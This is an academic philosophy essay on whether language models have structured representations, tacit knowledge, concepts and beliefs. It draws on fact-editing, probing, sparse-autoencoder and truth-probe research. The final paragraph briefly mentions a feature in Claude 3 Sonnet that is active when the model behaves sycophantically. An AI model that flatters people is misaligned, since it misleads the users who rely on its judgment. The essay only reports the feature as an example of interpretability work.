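Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that inner structure best explains an observed fact about minds, whereas Davies argued for such structure from what it takes to be a thinker at all. In 2004 he called this argument "relatively non-empirical". He had first presented it as an argument for "Aunty", a conservative character in Fodor's writing who would sooner accept neural networks than a language of thought. Davies claimed that Aunty's own views about thinking, which owed much to the logician Gottlob Frege, gave her a reason to accept a language of thought.

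If the argument works, discovering that human brains lack this structure would threaten the belief that people think. Martínez-Manrique reports Brian McLaughlin's view that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to networks becomes harder if systematicity is part of the concept of thought, because a network must then be systematic to count as thinking at all. McLaughlin is replying to the idea that this would protect networks by leaving them no empirical law to explain. Egan, who names Davies among her targets, sees no threat in either case, because on her minimalist view ordinary psychology does not require the brain to have this structure.

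The third step is the most open to doubt. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, argues that this step seems to confuse contents with their vehicles. Two thoughts can share part of their content without the states that carry them sharing a part. For example, someone may reason about a triangle with pen and paper, and later go through similar reasoning in her imagination. Hurley allows that the vehicle might include the pen and paper on the first occasion, though it couldn't on the second.

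Hurley illustrates the objection with two imaginary thinkers. Mycroft's brain has all the structure Davies requires, but a Martian philosopher programmed it and then abandoned him, and he does most of his thinking in an armchair. Marlowe has a neural network with no internal syntactic structure. He got his abilities from an ordinary upbringing among people who talk, and he continues to adjust them as he talks to others. Hurley thinks Marlowe has the better claim to be a genuine thinker. If thought needs causal systematicity at all, she suggests, that systematicity could lie in the larger process that gave him his abilities, which includes the structured language around him.

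Mycroft differs from Marlowe in history and way of life as well as inner structure, so a reader who prefers Marlowe may be responding to his history or way of life. A fairer comparison would give two people the same upbringing and conversations, but give one reusable parts and the other a vast set of separate links. Hurley's relaxed requirement wouldn't distinguish them, because the same structured language would explain both people's abilities. It also wouldn't distinguish a language model that memorised its training text from one that learned something more general. Evans's demand for a common partial explanation of different thoughts does distinguish them, and it seems right to keep that part of Davies's third step.

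### Why the pattern for coffee is a problem

Davies thought that networks that spread each representation over many units couldn't meet his condition of syntactic structure. A conventional program uses the same symbol for coffee wherever it occurs, but in such a network the pattern for coffee depends on the context. The pattern might include activity connected with hot liquid and porcelain when the coffee is in a cup, and activity connected with dry powder when it is in a tin.

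If no part of the pattern is the same in every context, nothing can engage a common mechanism each time. Different patterns may set off different processes, even if all of these processes lead to sensible conclusions about coffee. If they do, the network would have no tacit knowledge of any rule about coffee by Davies's standard, and the argument about concepts would imply that it wasn't thinking about coffee.

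Budding replies that the condition is stricter than necessary. In a language model, words with similar meanings tend to start out with similar vectors. She proposes that semantically similar inputs need only lie close together in the space of vectors, provided that this leads the network to process them the same way. In her example, it is enough that the sentences about the Eiffel Tower fall in one region and those about the Brandenburg Gate in another, even if the Eiffel Tower sentences have no identical element in common.

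She concedes more than she needs to in one respect. A transformer starts with the same vector for "coffee" in every sentence, apart from position, so the inputs do share an identical property at that point. But this property belongs to the word, not to its meaning. "Bank" also starts with the same vector whether the sentence is about money or a river, while "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that opened in Paris in 1889" start with nothing in common. Only the later influence of context separates the two uses of "bank", and it may also bring the two descriptions of the tower together. Davies's problem therefore arises in the later layers, where the model deals with meanings.

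### Is closeness enough?

A calculation with a hypothetical two-unit layer helps show what closeness can and can't do. The next layer outputs "Paris" if the first unit is more active than the second, and "Berlin" if it is less active.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence about the Eiffel Tower | 0.90 | 0.20 | Paris |
| Paraphrase of that sentence | 0.80 | 0.30 | Paris |
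| Odd sentence about the Eiffel Tower | 0.55 | 0.50 | Paris |
| Odd sentence about the Brandenburg Gate | 0.45 | 0.50 | Berlin |

A single comparison handles all the inputs, even though no two have the same pattern. This supports Budding against the claim that inputs must have the same pattern to engage a common mechanism.

The answer depends on which side of a boundary a sentence lies, not on how close it is to other sentences. The two odd sentences are only 0.10 apart but get different answers, while the ordinary and odd sentences about the Eiffel Tower are 0.46 apart and get the same one. All three sentences about the Eiffel Tower lie on the same side of the boundary. This is a physical property of the inputs, and it causes the answer, so it arguably meets Davies's condition without any need to weaken the condition.

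Words with very different meanings can also have similar vectors. "Hot" and "cold" appear in many of the same contexts, and so do "Paris" and "Berlin". If a network processed all nearby vectors alike, it would confuse words it has to tell apart. A tester therefore has to find out which differences between vectors the later layers respond to, because the distances alone don't show this.

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, gives a more developed account of this kind, suggesting that the vehicles of content in some networks are clusters of points in the space of possible activations. Points that are close together are similar starting points for later processing, because they send similar activity to the next layer through the same weights. Training has to bring together inputs that start far apart but need the same answer. Shea's example is NETtalk,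 a network from 1987 that learned to pronounce written English. Its designers trained it only to produce individual speech sounds, but when they grouped the activations in its middle layer by closeness, they found that this layer had separated vowels from consonants.

Shea's clusters also help with the worry that a shared property is too easy to find. Any set of inputs has some property in common, even if it is only being on the same list. The sentences that a memorising network links to "Paris" share the property of being linked to "Paris", but that doesn't explain why the network gets a new sentence right. A cluster helps explain the success if the new sentence falls in it and the network handles the sentence correctly for that reason. The relevant property must be one the network responds to as such, in both old and new inputs.

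Even so, Shea says that his account doesn't extend to conceptual representations or imply that networks of this type are fully compositional. A cluster for vowels lets a network treat vowels alike, but neither it nor the boundary between Paris and Berlin supplies a part that could recur in different thoughts. If Davies's fourth step requires only a shared property of this sort, the language of thought in his conclusion may be much less like a language than the name suggests.

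### Changing where the Eiffel Tower is

Budding's evidence that real language models meet the condition of causal systematicity comes from experiments by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first tried to find out where a model stores a fact, using a method called causal tracing. For a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle", they ran the model three times:

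1. They gave it the sentence and recorded all its activations.
2. They ran it again after adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less probable.
3. They kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

They repeated the third step for every layer and every token to see which activations were enough to bring the answer back. They averaged the results over 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, completed correctly. The noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation, at the subject's last token in the fifteenth of 48 layers, recovered 8.7 of those points. In the middle layers, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately mattered much more than the attention part.

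Meng and colleagues concluded that this part of a block works like a store of facts. It receives a vector **k**, the key, which represents the subject, and its weights turn the key into another vector **v**, the value, which carries information about the subject. If *W* is the table of weights, **v** = *W***k**. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they looked for a new value **v**\* that would make the model answer "Rome", and then changed *W* so that the Eiffel Tower's key **k**\* would produce it. The simplest change that does this is

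*W*′ = *W* + (**v**\* − *W***k**\*) **k**\*ᵀ / (**k**\* · **k**\*)

For any other key **k**, the edit adds the same correction, **v**\* − *W***k**\*, multiplied by (**k** · **k**\*) / (**k**\* · **k**\*). If all the keys have the same length, a key that points in almost the same direction as the Eiffel Tower's, with a cosine of 0.9, gets 90 per cent of the correction, and a key at right angles to it gets none. Meng and colleagues' formula also takes account of which keys are common, so that the edit disturbs other facts less.

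In GPT-2 XL, the edit made the new answer more probable than the old one in all the edited sentences and in 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, such as other landmarks in Paris, the true answer was more probable than the new one 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent in the unedited model. Budding takes this combination of high generalisation and fairly high specificity as preliminary evidence that the edited part is a common cause of the kind Davies described.

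The success with paraphrases comes partly from the fact that GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right. Its activation at "Tower" can't depend on anything later in the sentence, so "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower is the main attraction of" produce exactly the same key at that token. Sentences that put other words before the subject produce slightly different keys, so success with those does show that the model represents the subject in much the same way in different contexts, as Budding's weaker condition requires.

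The edit also resembles the design with one mechanism per landmark. It is supposed to move the Eiffel Tower and leave the Louvre in Paris, so its success shows that the model can treat these facts separately, but not that they share an element for Paris. There are some signs of a reusable element for Berlin, the new location. Budding describes a model that, after an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, said that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. The new value seems to have given the model access to other things it had learned about Berlin, which a link to the word "Berlin" alone might not have done.

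### Location and consequences

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that how strongly causal tracing linked a layer to a particular fact barely predicted how well editing that layer would change the fact. Edits to other layers often worked just as well. The choice of layer did matter, but some layers were better to edit than others regardless of where tracing had located the fact. The case for a common cause is therefore weaker than it would be if tracing had also identified the best layers to edit.

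This result is less puzzling if an edit can add a new cause without changing the old one. Someone who wants all of Ann's letters to go to a new address can change the address in Ann's own records or ask the post office to redirect them. Either method affects every letter to Ann and none of Ben's. If the redirection works, her letters must all pass through that post office, but her address need not have been stored there. Similarly, a successful edit shows that sentences about the Eiffel Tower pass through a common point where a change can affect them all, but it doesn't show that the original answer came from a mechanism at that point.

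Budding accepts that tracing may not reliably find the common causes. She also points out that several layers of a network may do similar jobs, so that the cause of an answer is spread over many of them, and that the same units usually take part in unrelated processes. None of this rules out tacit knowledge, since Davies's condition doesn't require a common mechanism to be in one place. But if the mechanism is spread over many layers, a test that changes one layer can't show that the whole mechanism has changed.

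A common cause should also affect whatever depends on the fact. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, its visitors would still pay in euros but would hear Italian in the street. In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested edited models on questions that required such a step, such as whom the British prime minister is married to after an edit changes who the prime minister is. The models could usually recall the new fact, but they failed on most of the questions that depended on it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found similar failures with about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any weight-editing method they tested.

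There are at least two explanations. The model may have stored other copies of the old fact that the edit missed, and used them to answer the harder questions. Or it may have learned some of the consequences directly from its training text, such as that people near the Eiffel Tower speak French, rather than inferring them from the tower's location. Editing the location would then leave the link between the tower and French intact. Either way, the edited mechanism isn't the only cause of the model's answers about where the tower is and what follows from that. The better results with prompts fit the evidence from the reversal curse that models use facts in the prompt more flexibly than facts stored in their weights.

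Even the success rates for direct questions depend on how researchers measure them. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that editing methods succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time in a realistic test of question answering, compared with 96.8 per cent under the usual procedure. The main reason for the gap was that the usual procedure gave the model the earlier words of the correct answer while it was producing the later ones. If the answer is "New York City", a model that has already received "New York" only has to add "City". Meng and colleagues got their figures from a different test, which compared the probabilities of two answers. That test is also lenient, because an edit can make "Rome" more probable than "Paris" and still leave the model likely to say something else.

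The best current evidence therefore supports a limited form of causal systematicity. A model does seem to process many sentences about a subject through a common representation of it, and changing how that representation is processed affects many of those sentences together. There is much weaker evidence that one mechanism underlies every use the model makes of a fact. Most of the evidence also comes from models that are now old. Budding thinks it reasonable to assume that newer models have tacit knowledge too, because they perform better, but better performance could come from either a common mechanism or a larger collection of separate ones.

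### Knowing a rule without having its concepts

If further experiments found a complete common mechanism behind the model's answers about the Eiffel Tower's location, the model would have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, but this needn't involve any concepts. Davies himself stresses this point, and English plurals illustrate it. Speakers add an "s" sound to "cat" and a "z" sound to "dog", depending on whether the vocal cords vibrate during the word's last sound. Children apply this rule to invented words, so they haven't just memorised the plurals, and a single mechanism may well produce all of them. But hardly any children have the concept of a voiced consonant, and most adults don't have it either.

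The child's knowledge of plurals is also useful for very little except forming and understanding words. Evans thought this was one of the main differences between tacit knowledge and belief. A rat that has become ill after eating a certain food will avoid it in future, and it may have no other use for its information about the food. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can avoid it, but she can also warn a friend, feed it to an enemy or conclude that the cook is dangerous. Her belief can serve any of these purposes because it involves the concept of poison, which combines with whatever else she thinks and wants.

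Budding doesn't claim that tacit knowledge amounts to this, and leaves aside whether it counts as knowledge. She notes that knowing the capital of France seems to require some idea of what a capital is. A model could meet all three of Davies's conditions with one mechanism that produced the answer "Paris" to every question about the Eiffel Tower's location, even if that mechanism had no effect on how the model planned a trip to see the tower.

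## Whether features inside networks play the role of concepts

To find out how much of a concept's role a state plays, researchers have to turn the question into experiments. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three conditions that many philosophical theories of representation share. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets all of them:

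- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Error.** The pattern can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A state can meet these conditions and still lack conceptual content. For example, the states in early vision that register zero-crossings carry information that later stages use, and they are sometimes wrong. The conditions are best treated as a minimum for a state to be worth considering as a concept.

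### Correcting a mistake about grammatical number

Millière and Buckner show how to test the conditions on a simple hypothesis, that a layer of a language model represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The test for information is a probe. If *X* is the subject's number and *Y* is the probe's answer, the information that *Y* carries about *X* is

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*)

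where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the number beforehand and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the answer is known. If half the subjects are plural, the uncertainty beforehand is one bit. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time for both singulars and plurals leaves 0.47 bits, so its answer carries 0.53. One that is right 51 per cent of the time carries only 0.0003 bits, which is more than nothing but hardly worth using. The probe should also be simple, because a complicated one might work out something that the model itself couldn't.

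Researchers can test whether a model uses information about the subject's number by erasing it, and this does make models worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Testing whether the state is in error takes more work. Suppose the model receives "The key to the cabinets" and continues with "are". The state may wrongly register the subject as plural, or it may be right and a later step may go wrong because "cabinets" is so close to the verb. If the probe classifies the state as plural, the researcher has reason to think the error is in the state, and she can check by changing the state to singular and seeing whether the model then continues with "is".

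A simple way to correct the state is to use a direction **d** of length one that separates singular from plural subjects. Suppose that activations for singular subjects average −2 along **d**, those for plural subjects average 2, and the activation **x** for this sentence is at 1.5. The researcher replaces **x** with **x** − 3.5**d**, which moves it to −2 and changes nothing at right angles to **d**. If the model now continues with "is", the wrong state probably caused the wrong verb.

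Millière and Buckner call such evidence defeasible because it presupposes a standard for what the state is supposed to register. That standard is fairly easy to defend here. Training rewarded the model for predicting verbs that people had written, most of which agreed with their subjects. The state helped the model predict these verbs by registering the subject's number, so registering a singular subject as plural is a mistake.

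The same procedure could test explanations of other mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model from Google, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher thinks this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing that representation from verb to noun should make BERT classify the sentence as grammatical.

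### Can a state represent something without being able to get it wrong?

Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) proposes similar conditions but leaves out the one about error. On this account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing that the system can exploit, exploiting the information enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it.

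Yetman leaves out error because accuracy and success don't always go together. Someone who systematically misreads an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about all the other streets. But the driver's map still misrepresents those streets, so the example doesn't show that a state could represent something without being able to misrepresent it. The error condition is also hard to give up for concepts, since anyone who can apply the concept of a bridge can misapply it.

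Yetman's other disagreement with Harding is more persuasive. Harding's conditions concern a particular task, whereas a map of Toronto should help its owner get from any point in the city to any other. Similarly, a state that registered bridges only during a geography quiz would fall well short of a concept of a bridge.

One of Yetman's examples of robust behaviour is a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no information about the rules or the board. It produced legal next moves 99.99 per cent of the time, and 99.98 per cent when the researchers removed a quarter of the tree of possible games from its training data. Millière and Buckner add that simple probes could read the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When researchers changed the encoded state of one square, the network's next move fitted the altered board.

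These states therefore carry information about the board, and the network uses that information. But later studies suggested that the network computes the position using many separate rules that sometimes conflict. Harding's and Yetman's conditions allow this, because they don't require a single mechanism to produce the state in every case.

### Lovering and Pavlick's tests

Fodor argued in 1998 that concepts must act as mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, be constituents of thoughts and of other concepts, and be shareable between people, and that many must be learned. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned most of these requirements into tests like those programmers use to check parts of a program.

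They invented 18 kinds of picture with names such as "dax" and "blick". Each kind combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two edges (clean or fuzzy). A dax, for example, had ovals with clean edges in a horizontal layout. There were 1,000 training pictures of each kind.

The researchers tested five image models. One had learned to label photographs, two were versions of OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions, and two had no training before this experiment. A simple classifier used each model's final activations to identify the kind of picture, and separate probes identified the picture's layout, shape and edges.

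| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Change only the layout, shape or edges of a picture and check the name | About 98% correct |
| Reuse | Train a probe for a property on some kinds of picture and test it on others | About 75% correct after training on one kind for each value of the property, and better after training on more |
| Modularity | Remove one property from the activations and check what the probes can still read | The probes mostly lost that property and kept the others |
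| Causation | Remove one property and check which names the classifier gives | All five models failed |

In another version of the grounding test, 99 per cent of the training pictures of each kind had the same colour. When the colours no longer matched, the models with earlier training still named about 75 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. So they had learned a good deal about shape and layout, even though colour alone would have been enough to name nearly all the training pictures.

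The failure on causation is the most important result for the theory of concepts. After the researchers removed information about layout from the activations, the probe could no longer detect it, but the classifier still distinguished kinds of picture that differed only in layout far more often than chance. The probe had found an element that recurred across many kinds of picture, as a concept should, but the classifier must have relied on something else in the activations to name those kinds.

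Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the models may have had a separate element for the whole combination as well as elements for its parts, just as a birdwatcher can recognise a robin at a glance but could also describe its breast and beak. To investigate, they looked for signs that earlier layers identified the parts and later layers assembled them. If the layers worked this way, mistakes about the parts should explain mistakes about the whole. For instance, if the probes at some layer were right about layout 90 per cent of the time, shape 80 per cent and edges 95 per cent, and their mistakes were independent, they would be right about all three 68 per cent of the time.

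The models' overall accuracy was roughly what this calculation would predict. When a probe misclassified the ovals in a dax as rectangles, the classifier should also have labeled the picture a blick, but in most models the two sets of mistakes agreed closely only at the last layer. A causal connection could still exist, because if a layer can't distinguish ovals from rectangles, the probe and the classifier might both answer at random and so make different mistakes.

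The removal method could also explain the result. It deleted the most prominent direction for a property, but the models may have stored the same property in other ways. Deleting more directions worsened performance on every property. The result therefore depends on both the models and the tools of 2022, and is now mainly of historical interest. Because the kinds were simple lists of properties, it also does not bear on thoughts in which order matters, such as the thought that John loves Mary.

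A later experiment on language models was more successful at changing outputs through a reusable element. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes how Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied models answering questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the models added a vector that changed their provisional answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added this vector while a model was processing other countries, the model could answer "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and in many others it only made the right capital more likely. Still, this is evidence of an element that plays much the same role for many different countries, as a concept of a capital would.

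### Finding features without choosing them first

Lovering and Pavlick decided in advance which concepts to look for. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, instead used an algorithm to find features and named them afterwards. The survey *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this approach unsupervised feature learning.

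The algorithm has to deal with superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting their directions overlap slightly. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation **x** from a large stock of directions:

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Here **b** is a fixed starting point, and each *f* is a non-negative number measuring how active a feature is. In a common version, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …). The constant λ sets how strongly training penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts for which a feature is most active and try to identify what those texts have in common.

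Beckmann and Queloz distinguish two properties that this procedure has to establish, sensitivity and specificity. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is sensitive if it responds whenever the bridge comes up, under any description, and specific if it responds strongly only then. A feature for bridges in general would be sensitive to the Golden Gate Bridge but not specific to it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature did well on both counts, though it also responded weakly to similar bridges and to other San Francisco landmarks.

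Later work has found other features that unite very different inputs. One, reported in 2025, responds to the word "eye" in several languages, to the colon in the face ":)" and to code that draws an eye.

But sparse autoencoders may not find the features that a model actually uses. Beckmann and Queloz note that features sometimes fail to generalise to new data, and that one feature may split into several when researchers train a different autoencoder. They also cite a study that found interpretable features in transformers with random weights, so a feature that makes sense to a human reader may not be something the model has learned.

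### The case for conceptual understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that features like the one for the bridge give a model conceptual understanding, the lowest of three levels in their account. They base all three levels on the idea that to understand something is to grasp connections. At the lowest level, a concept connects the many ways one thing can appear. At the middle level, a model connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. At the highest level, it finds a principle that explains many facts.

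Training a model to predict text encourages such connections. "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and "the orange bridge across the Golden Gate" often have similar continuations, so a model that treats them alike will make better predictions. The model won't learn a distinction that never improves its predictions. Beckmann and Queloz compare this with the pragmatist John Dewey's view that we test an idea by the consequences of acting on it.

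They also argue that features can be wrong. Training keeps the features that help a model perform well, so it can give a feature the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge, much as evolution gives a heart the function of pumping blood. If the feature then becomes active for a different bridge, that is an error. This is a reasonable way to meet the error condition, provided that training selected the feature for responding to the Golden Gate Bridge and not to something that usually accompanies it.

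The argument makes a good case that the feature is more than a reaction to a particular word. But it mainly concerns what activates the feature, and a concept also has to contribute to thoughts. Beckmann and Queloz say that when a feature stands for an individual thing, its level of activity measures something like how prominent that thing is in the input. The bridge feature would then be about equally active for "the Golden Gate Bridge is closed" and "the Golden Gate Bridge is open", as one would expect of a concept that is part of both thoughts. So a researcher also has to find out how the feature combines with whatever represents being closed or open, and what follows from each combination in the model.

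### What extreme amplification can reveal

When researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This is the best-known evidence that the model uses the feature. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the feature plays a causal role rather than merely being a correlate. This seems right, because amplifying the feature made the model produce text about that particular bridge, including its orange colour and its cables, rather than just garbling the output.

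Superposition is one reason to doubt that the feature does the same job at its normal strength. Suppose a second feature's direction overlaps slightly with the bridge feature's, with a cosine of 0.1, and each feature has a normal maximum of 10.

| Bridge feature | Resulting activity along the second direction |
|---|---|
| 10, its normal maximum | 1 |
| 100, ten times its maximum | 10 |

In ordinary use, the network can filter out the second feature's small unintended activity of 1. When the bridge feature is amplified to ten times its maximum, the second feature looks fully active even though nothing in the input concerns it. Amplification can therefore produce effects that the bridge feature never has on its own, and with thousands of overlapping directions, it may make many other features look active at once.

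Williams distinguishes two conditions that help explain what is missing. Processing has to be causally sensitive to a state, and the state's correspondence to something in the world has to explain the system's success at its tasks. Amplifying the bridge feature makes the model describe itself as a bridge, which shows causal sensitivity. It can't show that the feature helps the model succeed, because the amplified model performs worse at nearly all tasks.

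The model's claim to be a bridge is not good evidence that the feature can misrepresent, either. The researchers forced the feature to be active, so the false statement shows how the feature can affect the output. In the grammatical number case, the model made the mistake by itself, and correcting the state corrected the verb. A comparable test for the bridge would start with a question the model ordinarily gets wrong because it confuses two bridges. The researchers would check which bridge feature was active, replace it with the right one at a normal strength, and see whether the answer improved.

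### What counts as success for a language model

Williams developed the two conditions for states that represent through their relations to one another, as the points on a map do. For example, Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the similarities among language models' activations for colour words modestly matched the similarities among the colours themselves. Such resemblances are common and can be accidental. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

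A resemblance to colours could also be a side effect. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so a model might succeed by matching the pattern of word use, and match the pattern of colours only because the two patterns are alike. A researcher has to know the model's task to choose between these explanations.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people will write. To decide which task the model has, Williams suggests looking at which outcomes training reinforced. Ordinary training on text reinforces likely continuations, whether or not they are true. Many models then go through further training in which people compare their answers, and those people may prefer accurate ones. If they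 do, facts about Poland can help explain why a state survived training, even in a model that has only processed text.

### States that mark sentences as true

A concept of the bridge is only part of a thought. Someone who believes that the bridge is closed also takes the whole thought to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what it would take for a state inside a language model to play this part. They propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

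- **Accuracy.** The state should usually mark true sentences as true when the model is in a position to know.
- **Coherence.** It should treat a sentence and its negation as opposites, and treat sentences with the same meaning alike.
- **Uniformity.** Researchers should be able to read it in the same way whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or plants.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to say.

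Accuracy isn't enough because researchers can check it only on settled facts. A state that registered what most people in the West believe would pass, since most of them believe that Paris is in France, and it could also be coherent. Requiring uniformity is partly a convenience for researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might keep track of truth in different ways for different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single state would mark them.

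They illustrate use with a model that advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose researchers alter the model's state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that state. Such tests are harder than the one for grammatical number, because a belief's effect depends on the system's other goals. For example, an accurate belief is as useful for deceiving people as for informing them.

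### Why truth probes failed on negations

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that used a model's activations to distinguish true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. But the sentences included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. It stayed low even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

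A probe could do well on the original sentences by detecting whether a place and a description usually go together.

| Sentence | True? | Usual pairing? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes |
| Lyon is the capital of France | No | No |
| Paris is not the capital of France | No | Yes |
| Lyon is not the capital of France | Yes | No |

In sentences without negations, truth and the usual pairing always coincide. A probe that detected only the pairing would get every negated sentence wrong. The actual probes got close to 50 per cent of them right, so they must have detected something that doesn't consistently match either truth or the pairing.

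Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was different for positive and negated statements. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained such results with two directions: **g**, which separates true from false in both kinds of statement, and **h**, whose relation to truth reverses under negation. In simplified form, a true positive statement moves the activation by **g** + **h**, a true negated statement moves it by **g** − **h**, and a false statement of either kind moves it the opposite way from its true counterpart.

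A probe trained on positive sentences measures movement along **g** + **h**. If **g** and **h** are at right angles, a true negated sentence gets a score of

(**g** + **h**) · (**g** − **h**) = |**g**|² − |**h**|²

If the two directions have the same length, the score is zero and the probe performs at chance. If **h** is longer, the probe performs worse than chance. Training on both kinds of sentence can isolate **g**, and a probe built this way was about 94 per cent accurate. This greatly improves accuracy and one kind of coherence, but a probe alone can't show that the model uses the direction the probe has found.

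Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses the states that seemed to mark a statement as true or false. They changed those states while the model was judging a statement and checked whether its answer changed. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as the right sort of evidence, though a belief affects much more than the answer to a direct question about truth.

Negation matters for inferential role because it separates what a thought is about from what the thinker accepts. Anyone who accepts that the bridge is not closed has to reject that it is closed, and should draw different conclusions about the traffic. Both thoughts should contain the elements for the bridge and for being closed, but the state that marks "the bridge is closed" as true should change. If nothing in a model changed in this way, its states might register that someone had mentioned a closed bridge, but not whether the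 bridge was closed.

A better experiment would therefore test whether the features work together with the state that marks a claim as true or false. Researchers would tell a model that the bridge is not closed and check that it plans a route across. They would then alter only the state that marks "the bridge is closed" as false, so that it marks the claim as true. If the model switched to the tunnel, and changed its plans similarly in tests with a road or an airport instead of the bridge, its states would be working together much as a person's concepts and beliefs do.

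## Whether the tests settle which content a state has and who has it

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and found that the same direction in the model's activations was involved whenever the model took a bridge, a road or an airport to be closed, and that altering it changed the model's plans in the right way. They would still need a reason to say that the direction means *closed* rather than *best avoided*, since either content would lead to nearly all the same detours. They would also have to say who thinks that the bridge is closed, since a direction doesn't think anything.

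### Two concepts that fit the same examples

Researchers usually identify a network's concepts through examples. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) reviews several ways of doing this with image models. One method finds the part of each picture that most activates a unit and compares it with parts that people have labeled. Another constructs a picture that activates the unit as strongly as possible. A third takes pictures with and without some property and finds the direction that best separates their activations.

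Räz adopts an undemanding theory of concepts, on which a network only needs to sort things correctly and represent some inferential relations, such as that cats usually have fur. He argues that the methods are unreliable even by this standard, because a sample of the things a concept applies to doesn't determine what the concept means. For example, a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars seemed to have learned the concept of an aeroplane, but Räz suggests it may have learned to detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

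The same problem could arise with bridges.

| Picture | Is it a bridge? | Does it cross water? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension bridge over a strait | yes | yes |
| Stone bridge over a river | yes | yes |
| Road through a forest | no | no |
| Block of flats | no | no |
| Viaduct over a dry valley | yes | no |
| Pipeline over a river | no | yes |

If a researcher uses only the first four kinds of picture, *bridge* and *thing that crosses water* will agree on every test item, even across thousands of items. Viaducts and pipelines separate the two concepts, but she won't know to include them until she thinks of the second concept. An automatic method has the same limitation, since it can only choose from the labels it has. Räz compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that the best explanation on a list may be false because the true one isn't on the list.

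Some concepts apply to exactly the same things in every possible case. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, so no picture of a triangle could show which of these a state represents. Recombination can help if part of the state also responds to four-sided figures. The researcher can then try a non-square rhombus, which has equal sides but unequal angles, and a non-square rectangle, which has equal angles but unequal sides. A response to the rhombus alone would suggest that this part of the state concerns sides. The generality constraint can therefore help identify a state's content as well as decide whether that content is conceptual. But a detector that responded only to whole triangles would have no such part to test, and there might be no fact about which of the two concepts fitted it.

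A feature's label can also be wrong about what kind of thing the feature is. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. People can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, so the feature may be more like a character trait than a concept.

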